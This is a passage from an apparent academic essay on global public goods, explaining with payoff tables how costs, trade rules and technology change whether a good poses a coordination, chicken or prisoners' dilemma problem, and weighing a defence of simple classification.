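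Holzinger's *Common Goods, Matrix Games and Institutional Response* gives the usual links between rules and games. Weakest-link goods lead to a coordination problem, and summation goods lead to a prisoners' dilemma, as in the earlier three-country example. Best-shot goods lead to chicken, a game in which each country would pay if it had to but hopes the other will. But these links all depend on costs and benefits. Suppose either of two countries could supply a good alone, the good is worth 10 to each, and they split the cost if both agree to pay.

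| Total cost | Both pay | One pays | Neither pays | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 each | 2 for the payer, 10 for the other | 0 each | Chicken |
| 12 | 4 each | −2 for the payer, 10 for the other | 0 each | Prisoners' dilemma |

In both rows, one country is enough to provide the good, so it is a best-shot good. At a cost of 8, each country would rather pay alone than go without. At a cost of 12, neither would, so they need an enforceable agreement. Holzinger distinguishes more generally between being able to provide a good and being willing to.

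Institutions can change the game too. Holzinger considers two countries that each choose a strict or a lax pollution standard, where a strict standard contributes two units of clean air and a lax one contributes one. Each unit costs 4 and is worth 5 to the greener country and 3 to the other. If standards don't affect trade, the greener country chooses the strict standard and the other chooses the lax one, each regardless of what its neighbour does.

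Trade can change this in two ways. If each country can ban products that don't meet its own standard, manufacturers have to make two versions whenever the standards differ. Suppose this costs each country 2. If instead each country must accept the other's products, firms in the country with the lax standard have lower costs and take business from firms in the strict one. Suppose the strict country loses 2 as a result and the lax one gains 2.

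| Trade rules | Stable outcomes | Payoffs (greener country, other country) |
|---|---|---|
| Standards don't affect trade | Greener country strict, other lax | 7 and 5 |
| Each can ban the other's products | Both strict, or both lax | 12 and 4, or 6 and 2 |
| Each must accept the other's products | Both lax | 6 and 2 |

Clean air is a summation good in every row, and how highly each country values it doesn't change. Yet the first row is a dispute about distribution, since the greener country would gain 5 and the other would lose 1 if both set strict standards. The second is a coordination problem, and the third is a prisoners' dilemma. A trade rule can therefore change the problem without changing the good, as the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty did. Holzinger reports that countries have voluntarily harmonised their limits on car emissions since the 1950s, because making separate versions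 of a car is expensive for manufacturers. European companies used American standards as a benchmark because the American market was so important to them, and a large country can sometimes raise standards elsewhere in this way without a treaty.

Technology can change whether a good is public. Long and Woolley point out that file sharing made it hard to stop people from copying music, and that electronic charging made it possible to exclude drivers from central London's roads. A measure's class therefore depends on current technology and rules, and governments should expect to revise it.

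### Looking for the first obstacle

Supporters of a simple classification can reply that it is only meant to identify the first obstacle. In *What's in a Concept?*, Bodansky (2012) defends the idea of global public goods similarly. He thinks much of it was already familiar to international lawyers, but that it has been valuable for showing how different types of good raise different governance problems. Someone who learns that asteroid deflection needs one capable country, while polio eradication needs every country where the virus persists, knows where to begin, even without knowing how the negotiations will go.

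This claim answers the objections about fixed classes and about studying one threat at a time, because a government can classify each measure separately, and again when costs or rules change. It mostly answers the objection about unequal countries, since the minimum coalition can consist of the countries, companies or laboratories that matter. It partly answers the objection about beliefs, because the class helps identify whose doubts could stop the effort. But it is more modest than Harack's claim that the classes could quantify the danger of a risk.

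The defence fails when the number of participants isn't the first obstacle. Two countries could restrain most of the leading AI developers, but each may want to stay ahead of the other. A single country could have tried to deflect the asteroid 2024 YR4, but it would have had to decide which other countries should bear the risk if the attempt failed. In the talks on sharing pathogens and vaccines, governments have known from the start that most of the world has to take part, and they are still arguing about who must provide what. Parson reached a similar conclusion about Posner's attempt to fit four catastrophes into one cost-benefit framework. Arguments specific to each risk, rather than the framework, persuaded him that each deserved more attention.
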